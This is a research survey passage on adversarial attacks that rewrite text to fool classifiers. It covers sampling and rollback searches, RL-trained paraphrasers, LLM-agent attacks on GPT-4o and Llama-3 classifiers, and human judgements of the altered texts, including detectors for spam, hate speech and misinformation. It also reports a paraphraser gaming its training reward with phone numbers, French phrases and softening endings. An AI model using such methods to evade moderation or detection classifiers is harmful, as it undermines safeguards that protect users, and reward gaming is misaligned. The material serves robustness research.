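Accepting a worse sentence helps when a good rewrite needs two changes that only work together. For example, an invented review that calls a film "full of charm" scores −1.2 because the classifier still labels it correctly. Changing "full" to "rich" gives "rich of charm", which is ungrammatical and scores −1.9. Then changing "of" to "in" gives "rich in charm", which reads well, fools the classifier and scores −0.1. A search that rejected every drop in score would reject "rich of charm" and never reach the better sentence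 by this route. The sampler accepts "rich of charm" half the time. TextFooler has a related limitation, because it changes a word only if the swap immediately lowers the correct label's probability.

Xu and Veeramachaneni's attack won on four of seven datasets. Its average perplexity ratio on AG News was 1.0, compared with 7.0 for TextFooler, but its rewrites contained many more edits. The perplexity penalty stops once a rewrite is as predictable as the original, so a ratio near 1.0 is about what one would expect. Large language models now produce rewrites that are more predictable than the originals. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, the originals had a perplexity of 207 and the successful rewrites had perplexities between 73 and 111.

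The two papers' results on Yelp seem to disagree. In 2020, under the strict filter, the classifier was less than half as accurate against RewritingSampler as against TextFooler, but in 2021 word-level attacks did better on long reviews. Both the attack and the scoring had changed by then. The 2021 success rates have no common filter, so they also count TextFooler's awkward texts. Which attack looks stronger on Yelp may therefore depend on whether awkward texts are counted.

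### Putting the original words back

A sampler that sometimes accepts useless or harmful changes will accumulate edits that don't help the attack. *R&R*, short for "rewrite and rollback" (Xu and three co-authors, 2021, revised October 2022), adds a step to remove them. The paper is a revision of Xu and Veeramachaneni's. To rewrite text, the attack masks a span of neighbouring words and fills it in again. It can keep a change that has no immediate effect on the classifier if the change improves fluency or similarity. From time to time, it compares the current text with the original and undoes unnecessary edits.

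Suppose that after several steps, the attack has changed the review "the plot is thin but the cast is superb" to "the story is thin but this cast is excellent", which the classifier wrongly labels negative. The attack then restores the original words one at a time. Restoring "plot" and then "the" before "cast" leaves the label negative, so both words stay. Restoring "superb" changes the label back to positive, so the attack keeps "excellent". The final text differs from the original by one synonym, although earlier versions differed by more.

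A later attack combines sampling and restoring in a similar way, and its rules are easy to write down. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, score a text by multiplying two numbers:

π(u) ∝ (1 − probability of the correct label) × similarity to the original

A change that lowers the correct label's probability from 0.9 to 0.4 and the similarity from 0.98 to 0.90 raises this product from 0.098 to 0.54. The search also varies the number of changed words. Each step either changes one more word or restores one, and a version of the Metropolis–Hastings rule determines whether to accept the result.

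A second procedure then tries to reduce the number of edits. For each changed word, it proposes to keep the change with probability

exp(I) / (1 + exp(I))

where I is the word's saliency, or how much the classifier's raw score for the correct label falls when the original word is missing. A saliency of 3 gives a 95% chance of keeping the change, a saliency of 0 gives 50%, and a saliency of −1.3 gives 21%. The attack tests the restored text with another acceptance rule, then looks for better substitutes for the words that are still changed.

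Ni and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the review "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". Their attack fools the classifier by changing only "because" to "as". "Because" ranks eighth of the ten words by saliency, so an attack that works in that order would reach it late. PWWS changes three other words and still fails. The genetic algorithm succeeds but changes "thrillers" to "science".

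On AG News with a BERT classifier, *R&R* reports success rates of 54.1% for its own attack, 28.8% for CLARE and 16.8% for TextFooler, counting only texts with a USE similarity above 0.95. The lead of 25.3 percentage points over CLARE is larger than usual. Across five datasets, the paper reports leads over the best earlier attack of 16.2, 12.8 and 14.0 points for three types of classifier.

The similarity cut-off probably accounts for part of these leads. R&R includes similarity in the score it optimises, which steers it towards texts that pass the filter. CLARE's search has a looser similarity limit, and its texts averaged only 0.76 in similarity in its developers' own test.

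### How much of this is rewriting

*R&R* groups its own method with word-level attacks, and Ni and colleagues do the same with theirs. The description fits Ni and colleagues' attack exactly, because a substitute must appear both among the masked language model's top predictions and in a dictionary of related words. Their attack is therefore synonym substitution with a more elaborate search.

The MIT attacks are harder to categorise. They don't require a new word to be similar to the old one, as long as the whole sentence stays close to the original. This permits the change of voice in the Turkey headline, and by this test all three attacks count as sentence rewriting. But a high similarity cut-off favours texts with few changes, and rollback removes many of the changes that remain. The success rate also counts a text with one new synonym the same as a text with a new structure. R&R's 54.1%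 is therefore good evidence that a better search finds more adversarial examples close to the original, but it doesn't measure how often a change of sentence structure fools the classifier.

The group later moved towards smaller edits. Xu's 2023 doctoral thesis, *Towards Deployable Robust Text Classifiers*, presents R&R as a way to improve the quality of adversarial examples. Because attacks that search through combinations of words need many queries, Xu also proposes the attack that changes a single word, and trains classifiers on its examples. The same group produced the software Chandler describes for testing and improving classifiers.

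An attack's speed matters a great deal for training. At 15.8 seconds per text, a sentence-rewriting attack would take about 22 days to rewrite all 120,000 AG News training items once on one machine. TextFooler, at 0.45 seconds per text, would take about 15 hours. The 2020 paper suggested using RewritingSampler to produce extra training data but left this to future work. The June 2021 revision of Xu and Veeramachaneni's paper was the first in this line of work to include classifiers trained on rewritten sentences.

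## Paraphrases written by trained and prompted language models

The attacks described so far edit a sentence one position or short span at a time. A generative language model can instead rewrite the whole sentence. The result usually reads well and can have any length or structure. However, the attacker has less control over meaning, because the model can add or drop a detail anywhere, while a word swap leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

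A paraphrasing model also queries the classifier only to test finished sentences, whereas TextFooler uses one query per word just to rank the words. SCPN, a paraphraser from 2018, produces a handful of rewrites without any feedback from the classifier. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) tested SCPN on four misinformation tasks. It used about 12 queries per text and changed the classifier's answer on 41% to 82% of texts, depending on the task. But the rewrites' average similarity to the original texts was only 0.09 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many had probably lost the original meaning.

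### Rewarding a paraphraser for misleading a classifier

Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, took a model that could already paraphrase and trained it further to mislead one particular classifier. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the well-rewarded ones. The reward for turning a text x into x′ was

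r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 · δ · V))

where V is how far the paraphrase lowers the classifier's probability for the correct label, and δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every validity check and 0 if it fails any. A valid paraphrase that lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.75 earns 35 × 0.15 = 5.25. An invalid one earns nothing, however badly it misleads the classifier. A drop of 0.29 already earns the maximum, so a paraphrase can collect the full reward without changing the label.

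A paraphrase had to pass five checks:

- A natural language inference model gives less than a 0.2 probability that it contradicts the original.
- The cosine between the two sentence embeddings is at least 0.8.
- A model trained to judge grammatical acceptability gives it a probability of at least 0.5.
- Its length is within 30 characters of the original's.
- It does not start or end with a contrast word such as "however" or "nonetheless", unless the original does.

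Roth and colleagues added the last two after the model had learned to write very short sentences and to soften reviews with contrast words. The model also inserted phone numbers, switched a phrase into French and cut sentences off halfway. To keep the language coherent, they penalised the model during training for moving too far from the original paraphraser.

After training, the model wrote 48 paraphrases of each test text, and the attack succeeded if the classifier mislabelled at least one valid paraphrase. The test texts were 359 extracts from film reviews and 159 fragments of financial news, none longer than 32 tokens. Before the extra training, the paraphraser succeeded on at most 30.6% of the reviews and 21.4% of the news. The table compares the trained version with word-level attacks that had to pass the same five checks. (The paper's running text gives lower figures for the trained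 paraphraser, 61.9% and 82.0%, but both of its results tables give the ones below.)

| Attack | Film reviews: success (%) | Queries | Financial news: success (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7 | 52 | 50.9 | 72 |
| BAE, replacement only | 65.2 | 53 | 60.4 | 76 |
| Genetic search over synonyms | 86.9 | 512 | 76.1 | 860 |
| Beam search over replacements, insertions and deletions | 93.9 | 976 | 91.2 | 1,331 |
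| Trained paraphraser | 85.5 | 48 | 88.1 | 48 |

The strongest word-level attack still succeeded more often than the paraphraser on both datasets, though it needed 20 to 28 times as many queries. On a third dataset, where a BERT classifier sorted questions by the kind of answer they call for, the paraphraser succeeded 95.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the word-level attack.

The count of 48 queries excludes those made during training. After each pass through the 2,972 training reviews, the model wrote 48 paraphrases of every review to update its estimate of the average reward, using about 143,000 queries. Three such rounds use more queries than the most query-intensive word-level attack uses on all 359 test reviews, and training could last up to 100 passes. The paraphraser therefore saves queries only for an attacker with a very large number of texts. Results varied widely between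 training runs, and the table shows the best runs.

Many of the successful attacks changed the text's correct label. Three team members, who did not know which attack had produced each text, judged whether altered versions of 41 financial news items kept the original sentiment. The sentiment stayed the same in 59% of cases for the trained paraphraser, 50% for the strongest word-level attack and 100% for the untrained paraphraser. The sample is too small to show a reliable difference between 59% and 50%, but the trained model had clearly learned from its reward to do something other than paraphrase.

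The printed examples suggest how this happens. In a good paraphrase, net sales that "decreased" from 59.9 to 49.8 million euros become net sales that "were limited" to 49.8 million. The news is still bad, but the classifier labels it neutral. In a poor paraphrase, a complaint about a film's unlikable characters gains the ending "but there is something", which appears in nearly all of that review's printed paraphrases from this version of the model. The ending softens the criticism, as "nonetheless" would, but the check on contrast words does not catch it.

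### Multiplying success by similarity

Counting every changed label as a success hides such problems, and a fixed similarity cut-off is hard to choose. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion's benchmark, BODEGA, replaces the cut-off with a product. It covers classifiers for hyperpartisan news, propaganda, rumours and false claims, and scores each altered text by

BODEGA score = confusion × semantic score × character score

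Confusion is 1 if the classifier's answer changes and 0 otherwise. The semantic score is BLEURT, limited to between 0 and 1. The character score is 1 minus the ratio of character edits to the length of the longer text. An attack's overall score is the average over all texts.

The formula penalises rewording even when the meaning survives. A faithful paraphrase with a semantic score of 0.9 that shares only half its characters with the original scores 0.45. A text in which a changed year makes a true claim false might have a semantic score of 0.8 and a character score of 0.99, for a total of 0.79. Of the eight attacks that the benchmark paper tested, the word-level BERT-Attack scored highest on three tasks and the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues on the fourth. SCPN scored between 0.00 and 0.11.

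*Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public contest in 2024 that ranked six teams by the same score. Two teams that replaced words led with averages of 0.75 and 0.71, compared with 0.43 for BERT-Attack. The winners, who describe their entry in *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), combined several word-level attacks to maximise the BODEGA score, trying another if one failed on a text.

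The organisers then had people compare 100 successful texts from each team's attack on a fact-checking classifier with the originals. The winners' texts had an automatic score of 0.80 on this task, but only 11% of those sampled kept their meaning, compared with 7% for the runners-up. Many of the winners' edits had changed a time or a place. The organisers chose fact-checking because almost any changed detail matters, which makes it an unusually severe test.

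One team in a contest prompted Llama 3 and Mistral for paraphrases, which did no better than the team's own genetic algorithm. That algorithm mostly split words and replaced letters with lookalikes. The contest's score rewards small edits, so its results are weak evidence about whether paraphrases preserve meaning better than word swaps do.

### Rewriting with few queries

The runners-up in the contest needed more than 15,000 queries per text in their hardest task. A social media platform would probably block a user long before they sent that many. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore introduces TREPAT, an attack designed for a limit of 50 queries per text.

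TREPAT splits a text into phrases or sentences, has a language model rewrite each piece, and breaks every rewrite into separate changes. In "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent", for instance, the model replaced "rise of" with "surge in", "is resulting in" with "has caused" and "discontent" with "unease". TREPAT tries these changes alone and in combination, keeping the five most promising versions at each stage, until the classifier's answer changes. A simpler variant submits the whole rewrites to the classifier.

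The table gives BODEGA scores against BERT classifiers. The word-level column shows the best of three attacks.

| Task | Average words per text | Word-level | TREPAT, whole rewrites | TREPAT, separate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 0.231 | 0.156 | 0.231 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 0.229 | 0.378 | 0.335 |
| Rumours | 320 | 0.031 | 0.099 | 0.118 |
| Hyperpartisan news | 709 | 0.073 | 0.265 | 0.172 |

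One of the two TREPAT variants scored highest or tied for highest in 15 of 16 comparisons across four types of classifier. The exception was propaganda detection with a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, where BERT-Attack scored 0.250 and TREPAT 0.238.

Much of the advantage on long texts comes from the query limit. BERT-Attack also starts by ranking words, so it uses all 50 queries on a 709-word article before replacing a word, and it scored zero on hyperpartisan news. A version that picks words at random avoids this problem and scored the 0.073 shown in the table. Earlier comparisons in which word-level attacks did best on long reviews had no such limit. When Przybyła, McGill and Saggion raised the limit to 250 queries, a word-level attack from the contest moved ahead of TREPAT.

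Splitting the rewrites into separate changes makes the attack succeed less often but keeps the text closer to the original meaning. On the propaganda task, whole rewrites fooled BERT on 56% of sentences with an average semantic score of 0.54, compared with 39% and 0.71 for separate changes.

Two linguists also compared TREPAT's texts with those of the best word-level attack, across 350 originals. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT's text as better at preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. They chose it as more natural in 40% of cases on fact-checking, rising to 59% on hyperpartisan news. One original stated that Sleipnir, a horse in Norse myth, has eight legs. BERT-Attack changed this to six legs, while TREPAT wrote "eight hooves!", which is odd but keeps the number. When TREPAT's wording was clumsy, it was often repetitive, as in "an american 1986 american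 movie". The linguists only compared the two attacks, so their judgements do not show how many of TREPAT's texts kept their meaning well enough to count as adversarial examples.

### Cooperating models against GPT-4o and Llama 3

The classifiers in those tests were all trained on labelled examples. *From Insight to Exploit*, from November 2025, attacks GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B when they are prompted to classify text without task-specific training. The attacker sees only the predicted label. One copy of a language model explains why the classifier probably gave that label, a second turns the explanation into guidance for a rewrite, a third writes it, and a fourth rates its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. They repeat this for up to eight rounds, using at most nine queries to the classifier.

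The table gives success rates in percent. PromptAttack, the comparison method, also uses a language model to alter the text, but gives it fixed instructions for changing characters, words or whole sentences.

| Texts | GPT-4o, cooperating models | GPT-4o, PromptAttack | Llama-3-70B, cooperating models | Llama-3-70B, PromptAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 51.5 | 1.0 | 63.5 | 0.0 |
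| Other spam | 47.4 | 0.0 | 61.3 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech | 96.8 | 0.0 | 98.9 | 1.1 |
| Toxic comments | 75.0 | 0.0 | 86.0 | 0.0 |
| False political claims | 65.5 | 1.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The study did not run TextFooler, which needs confidence scores. PromptAttack is the closest available word-level comparison, but it can also paraphrase, so the gap is better evidence of the value of feedback than of a difference between rewriting and word swaps.

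The attack's weak point is its similarity check, which accepted a rewrite if GPT-4o rated it at least 7, or if Llama rated it at least 6. The average cosine similarity between GPT-4o's rewrites and the originals, measured with the Universal Sentence Encoder, was only 0.46 to 0.65. The researchers argue that these cosine scores are misleading, which fits Morris's results with antonyms. The encoder gave 0.82 to a pair of sentences calling a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure", while GPT-4o rated the pair only 1 out of 10. However, Llama gave high ratings to some rewrites that kept only fragments of the original message.

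Many rewrites also removed the content the classifier was meant to detect. One printed example of hate speech replaces an insult with "this person", and a toxic comment loses its swearing. In a false political claim, a congressman who "is responsible for" a loan guarantee becomes one who "supported" it, which might be true. A classifier that changes its label on such texts may be right, so the 96.8% for hate speech is not a reliable measure of GPT-4o's errors. The figures for spam, about half, are more believable because a politely worded advertisement can still be spam, although those rewrites often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders.

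The rewrites are fluent. A perplexity filter that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary texts missed at least 95% of the successful rewrites that the full attack produced with GPT-4o.

### Large models as classifiers

Making a classifier larger does little on its own to protect it. In the BODEGA tests, when attacks had to make non-credible texts pass as credible, the best attack score on fact-checking was higher against the 7-billion-parameter Gemma (0.52) than against BERT (0.41). On hyperpartisan news, the best score was lower against Gemma (0.31) than against BERT (0.57). When any change in the classifier's answer counted as a success, Gemma was clearly harder to attack on two tasks and slightly easier on the other two. TREPAT's results were similarly mixed.

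*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) seems to show a much larger difference. TextFooler succeeded on 94% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly but never against Flan-T5, a larger model, and BERT-Attack never succeeded against RoBERTa. However, one of the RoBERTa tests attacked only seven texts, and seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The setup is also doubtful, because BERT's accuracy before the attack was 48% on a two-label task, no better than guessing. In the 2024 contest, word-level attacks fooled a RoBERTa classifier on nearly every fact-checking text, even after adversarial training.

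How a large model is made into a classifier may matter more for its robustness than its size. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a synonym-substitution attack that sees only the classifier's labels and makes at most 100 queries. It looks for a small group of words that keep the prediction from changing, such as "great" and "character" in one film review, and replaces them. Models that classified from instructions alone were highly vulnerable, while those trained further on the task were more robust. The models included Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, which is much smaller than GPT-4o, so the finding may not extend to the largest systems. BERT remains easy to fool, with *SEP-Attack* (2026) reporting success rates close to 100% against it on IMDB reviews.

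None of these studies ran the same search against both BERT and GPT-4o. The closest comparison is a transfer test in *From Insight to Exploit*, which gave the successful rewrites to other classifiers. A BERT model that had recognised every original toxic comment recognised 32% of the rewrites that had fooled GPT-4o. The test favours BERT, because the search had selected those rewrites for fooling GPT-4o.

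## What human readers make of the altered sentences

In the largest test so far of how people read adversarial examples, readers gave the original label to 86% of TextFooler's texts but only 55% of those from two attacks that choose words to fit the sentence. They also thought a computer had altered most of the texts. Far fewer people have judged rewritten sentences. Those who did often found the rewrites more fluent than synonym-swapped texts, but the rewrites did not keep the original label more reliably.

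### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Most developers of attacks had asked only a few people to check their texts: two for TextFooler, three for BAE and five for CLARE. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* surveyed 378 adults online, 178 of them recruited through notices on LinkedIn and university networks and 200 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys.

The researchers ran nine word-level attacks from the TextAttack library on classifiers for film and business reviews. They used only altered texts that had fooled the classifier, and no text was longer than 50 words. Each participant first saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order, never two versions of the same one. For each text, the participant chose "positive" or "negative", rated how clear the meaning was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Each participant then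 compared four other altered texts with their originals.

Overall, readers gave the official label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They judged 60.3% of the altered texts and 21.4% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. When they knew how many words the attack had changed, they picked out 52% of those words.

The table shows all nine attacks. Two are later versions of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm. The particle swarm attack moves a group of candidate texts towards the best ones found so far, and takes its substitutes from a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning. Readers rated clarity and preservation of meaning from 1 to 4.

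| Attack | Source of substitutes | Original label (%) | Judged altered (%) | Clarity | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved genetic algorithm | Synonym-oriented embeddings | 87.5 | 59.1 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Greedy search from 2018 | Synonym-oriented embeddings | 86.8 | 63.9 | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | Synonym-oriented embeddings | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic algorithm | Synonym-oriented embeddings | 84.2 | 46.5 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
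| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1 | 63.9 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| Particle swarm | Dictionary of meaning units | 63.5 | 68.5 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 50.6 | 2.64 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 55.9 | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| Unaltered texts | | 88.8 | 21.4 | 3.44 | |

The four attacks that use synonym-oriented embeddings kept the label almost as often as unaltered texts did, and the researchers found no significant difference. The other five kept it significantly less often. Each attack's label figure comes from 88 to 233 judgements, so small differences could be chance, but the 30-percentage-point gap between TextFooler and CLARE is far too large to be explained by chance.

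The suspicion figures are probably too high for typical attacks. The researchers deliberately included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, and readers became more suspicious as the number of changes grew. TextFooler usually changes about 17% of the words in a one-sentence film review. The two genetic algorithms can change at most 20%, which probably helps explain the faster one's low figure of 46.5%. The number of changes had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

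### Clear sentences with the opposite opinion

CLARE's sentences were easier to understand than TextFooler's. When readers compared altered texts with their originals, they saw new grammatical errors in 16.4% of CLARE's texts and 50.5% of TextFooler's. But they thought CLARE's texts preserved the meaning much worse than TextFooler's did.

With two labels, a reader who guesses will be right half the time, so a figure of 55.4% could mean that readers were confused. CLARE's high clarity score suggests instead that they understood the sentences, many of which now expressed the opposite opinion. A rough calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose an attack reverses the sentiment of a share s of its texts, and readers otherwise make as many errors as they do on unaltered texts. Then

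share given the original label = 0.888 × (1 − s) + 0.112 × s

s is about 43% for BAE and CLARE, and about 4% for TextFooler. These are only estimates, because some altered texts are neutral or muddled rather than reversed.

Choosing words that fit the sentence made the texts smoother but did not preserve their meaning. The damage may be smaller in tasks such as sorting news by topic, where replacing a word with its opposite often leaves the topic unchanged. BERT-Attack's texts were less clear than those of BAE and CLARE but kept their original label more often, perhaps because its language model receives the original word as input.

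The paper's analysis may have reversed the answers to a question about grammar. The questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that it had no errors, but the analysis may have counted "yes" as a report of errors. That would explain the surprising apparent result that readers reported grammatical errors more often in altered texts that they took to be human-written. If so, readers actually judged 73% of the texts they found ungrammatical to be computer-altered, and only 44.6% of those they found grammatical. The reversal would also explain why CLARE had the most errors of any attack when readers saw its texts alone, but the fewest new ones when they saw the originals too.

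### How many swaps keep the meaning

An altered text can keep its original label even when its meaning changes. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, ten crowd workers per text rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic algorithm's averaged 2.70, both below the researchers' standard of 4. In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

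The stricter version of TextFooler requires closer synonyms and checks the grammar. Readers gave its texts average ratings of 3.94 to 4.18 on three sets of reviews, compared with 3.05 to 3.41 for the original attack. In a separate test, workers tried to tell real film reviews from altered ones. They were right 69.2% of the time with TextFooler's texts and 58.8% with the stricter version's, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the real ones as altered, close to the 61.5% and 21.4% in the larger study. Synonym substitution can produce texts that readers mostly accept, but under the stricter rules the attack succeeded on only 5% to 14% of reviews.

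Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. They tested four attacks on news items and business reviews. For each attack, crowd workers looked at 100 word swaps, each shown in a short fragment of text, and rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the swap preserved the fragment's meaning. A swap counted as preserving meaning if its average rating was at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

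| Attack | Average rating (1–7) | Valid swaps (%) | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24 | About 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13 | Slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7 | Under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3 | About 1% |

The last column is a calculation, because nobody rated the complete texts. An attack counts as valid only if every one of its swaps is valid. If q is the share of valid swaps and p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, then

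share of valid attacks ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ

With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid. The chance falls to about 6% for two words and 1.4% for three.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues accept that they are not, but think the formula still overestimates the share of valid attacks, partly because readers should be harder to satisfy when several words have changed. It could also underestimate that share, because some texts may be easier to alter well and good swaps may be concentrated in those texts. In the extreme case, where each text's swaps are either all good or all bad, about 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid.

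This conclusion is consistent with the finding that readers gave 86% of TextFooler's texts their original label. In one lukewarm review, TextFooler changed a film's "clever bits" to "clever smithereens", and the classifier's label switched from negative to positive. The new phrase makes no sense, but it does not make the review favourable. Such a text shows a real classifier error, even though it would fail a test of meaning.

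BAE does badly by both standards, and the way attacks are scored may contribute. In Hauser and colleagues' experiments, it succeeded on only 14% of news items and 31.5% of business reviews. Readers normally judge only the successful attempts, and attempts that reverse the sentiment are more likely to succeed.

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, used WordNet instead of human readers to check 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in news items. Only 20.2% of the new words were synonyms of the original word as used in the sentence. Another 75.4% were synonyms of the word in a different sense. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would match, but "urge" is a synonym for another sense of "recommend".

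Few of the candidate words that attacks choose from were synonyms in the right sense. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the synonym-oriented embeddings, the average number of such synonyms was 0.22. Among BERT's top 30 predictions for a hidden word, it was 0.08, rising to 0.14 when the original word was left in the input.

Readers would probably find the substitutes better than these numbers suggest. A program guessed each word's sense, and WordNet often separates senses so finely that the wrong one may still fit. A word can also be a reasonable substitute without being listed in WordNet as a synonym. More than 27 of the 30 candidates were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the original word, and Chiang and Lee did not ask people to rate them.

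Hauser and colleagues also object that the cut-offs in the stricter version of TextFooler exclude many swaps that readers had accepted, while Chiang and Lee object that it still allows too many bad ones. A high similarity cut-off favours other forms of the same word, such as "films" for "film". When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into grammatical news items, the grammar checker used by the stricter attack reported an average of only 0.97 errors. However, a wrong verb ending rarely changes a text's label, so these clumsy texts can still be adversarial examples.

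### People try to make the swaps themselves

If word swaps read badly only because algorithms choose poor words, swaps chosen by people should read better. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* tested this with 43 crowd workers. Each tried to make a RoBERTa classifier mislabel four film reviews by replacing single words. The screen highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and showed the effect of each change. The workers had to make at least 15 attempts per review.

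The workers fooled the classifier on 86% of reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and on 49% when they had to preserve both. Other people then rated the sentiment and naturalness of the results. Of the workers' successful texts, 58% still had the original sentiment, compared with 93% for TextFooler and 82% for BAE. Multiplying each method's success rate by the share of its successful texts that kept their sentiment suggests that the workers fooled the classifier without changing the sentiment on about 28% of reviews, while TextFooler did so on about 92%.

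The workers' texts were not clearly more natural either. Among the successful texts that kept their sentiment, naturalness fell by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale for the workers and 0.67 for TextFooler, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the workers produced fewer than 50 such texts, too few to rule out a moderate advantage over TextFooler.

This partly answers the critics. Some of the awkwardness seems to come from the rule that attacks may only replace one word at a time, which limits people too. In one review, a worker replaced "dullest" with "simplest", while TextFooler used "neatest" and BAE produced "liest", which is not a word. The workers made far fewer attempts than the algorithms, averaging 10.9 queries per successful example compared with 515 for TextFooler, so more time might have improved their sentences. The researchers suggest letting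 people reword whole phrases in future experiments.

The length of the texts may explain why BAE kept the sentiment much more often here than in the study with 378 readers. The texts here were IMDB reviews, which are usually long, and BAE changed only 4% of their words. Replacing one word with its opposite rarely changes the verdict of a long review, but it can easily change that of a 20-word text.

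### Ratings of the MIT rewrites

Rewriting a sentence can produce better text than substituting synonyms but preserve the original label less often. In 2021, crowd workers gave AG News items rewritten by Xu and Veeramachaneni's attack, developed at MIT, an average quality rating of 4.33, compared with 3.58 for items altered by TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. On single-sentence film reviews, however, the workers' labels matched the original labels 57.5% of the time for one version of the rewriting attack and 73.5% of the time for TextFooler.

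The group collected new ratings for *R&R*, holding both attacks to the same strict similarity cut-off. Two workers rated each of 100 sentences per attack. Each cell in the table gives similarity to the original (1–5), fluency (1–5) and label match (0–1), in that order. Workers did not rate label match for fake news because the researchers thought it would be too hard for them.

| Texts | TextFooler | CLARE | R&R |
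|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3.93 / 3.58 / 0.90 | 3.75 / 3.65 / 0.93 | 4.12 / 3.87 / 0.99 |
| Single-sentence film reviews | 3.30 / 3.49 / 0.92 | 2.44 / 3.33 / 0.74 | 3.48 / 3.61 / 0.85 |
| Questions | 3.25 / 2.88 / 0.88 | 3.00 / 3.00 / 0.75 | 3.59 / 3.14 / 0.89 |
| Hate speech | 3.76 / 3.61 / 0.46 | 3.89 / 4.41 / 0.81 | 3.59 / 3.94 / 0.76 |
| Fake news | 3.58 / 3.58 / – | 3.67 / 3.65 / – | 3.81 / 3.87 / – |

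R&R had the highest similarity and fluency on four of the five datasets. Its good examples are small edits, such as changing "the impressive cast list" to "this impressive cast list" in a review that later calls the film "pure junk". That edit changed the classifier's prediction to positive.

R&R does less well on label match. It scored highest of the attacks on news, about the same as TextFooler on questions, and lower than TextFooler on film reviews. With 100 sentences per attack, the 0.07 gap on film reviews could easily be chance, but it is in the same direction as the 2021 result. Both attacks had much higher label match on film reviews than in 2021, so the strict cut-off probably explains some of R&R's improvement.

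R&R did worst on the hate speech dataset, where CLARE beat it on all three measures and even TextFooler's texts were closer to the originals in meaning. The researchers suspect that the Twitter posts were too noisy for the automatic scores that guide the attack. The ratings don't support their conclusion that at least 76% of R&R's texts keep their label. Workers who were unsure gave 0.5, so an average of 0.76 means that workers clearly agreed with the label in at most 76% of cases. If nobody disagreed, the figure would be 52%.

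Two ratings per sentence are also few for such subjective questions. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many crowd workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved a sentence's meaning. The researchers had to clarify the instructions and add test questions to catch careless answers. The workers for R&R had good approval records, but the paper doesn't mention test questions. Its table also gives no ratings for unaltered texts, so it is hard to tell how much of the low label match on hate speech comes from the attacks and how much from raters disagreeing with the dataset's labels.

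### Readers of language-model paraphrases

Studies of rewritten sentences are all much smaller than the one with 378 readers. The most careful comparison of language-model rewrites with word swaps is probably by Przybyła and colleagues. Their two linguists, who did not know which attack had produced each text, mostly preferred TREPAT's texts for meaning. On a sample that both judged, when both had a preference, they agreed 75% of the time about meaning and 63% about naturalness. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so the mixed results for naturalness are weak evidence.

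The linguistic analysis in that work shows why a larger edit can preserve meaning better than a smaller one. In a sentence about a newspaper, TREPAT changed "verified facts" to "confirmed data", which barely affects the meaning. BERT-Attack changed only one word, but it replaced the newspaper's name, "Guardian", with "forward". Language models, however, tend to replace crude or toxic wording with euphemisms, which can take a text too far from the original.

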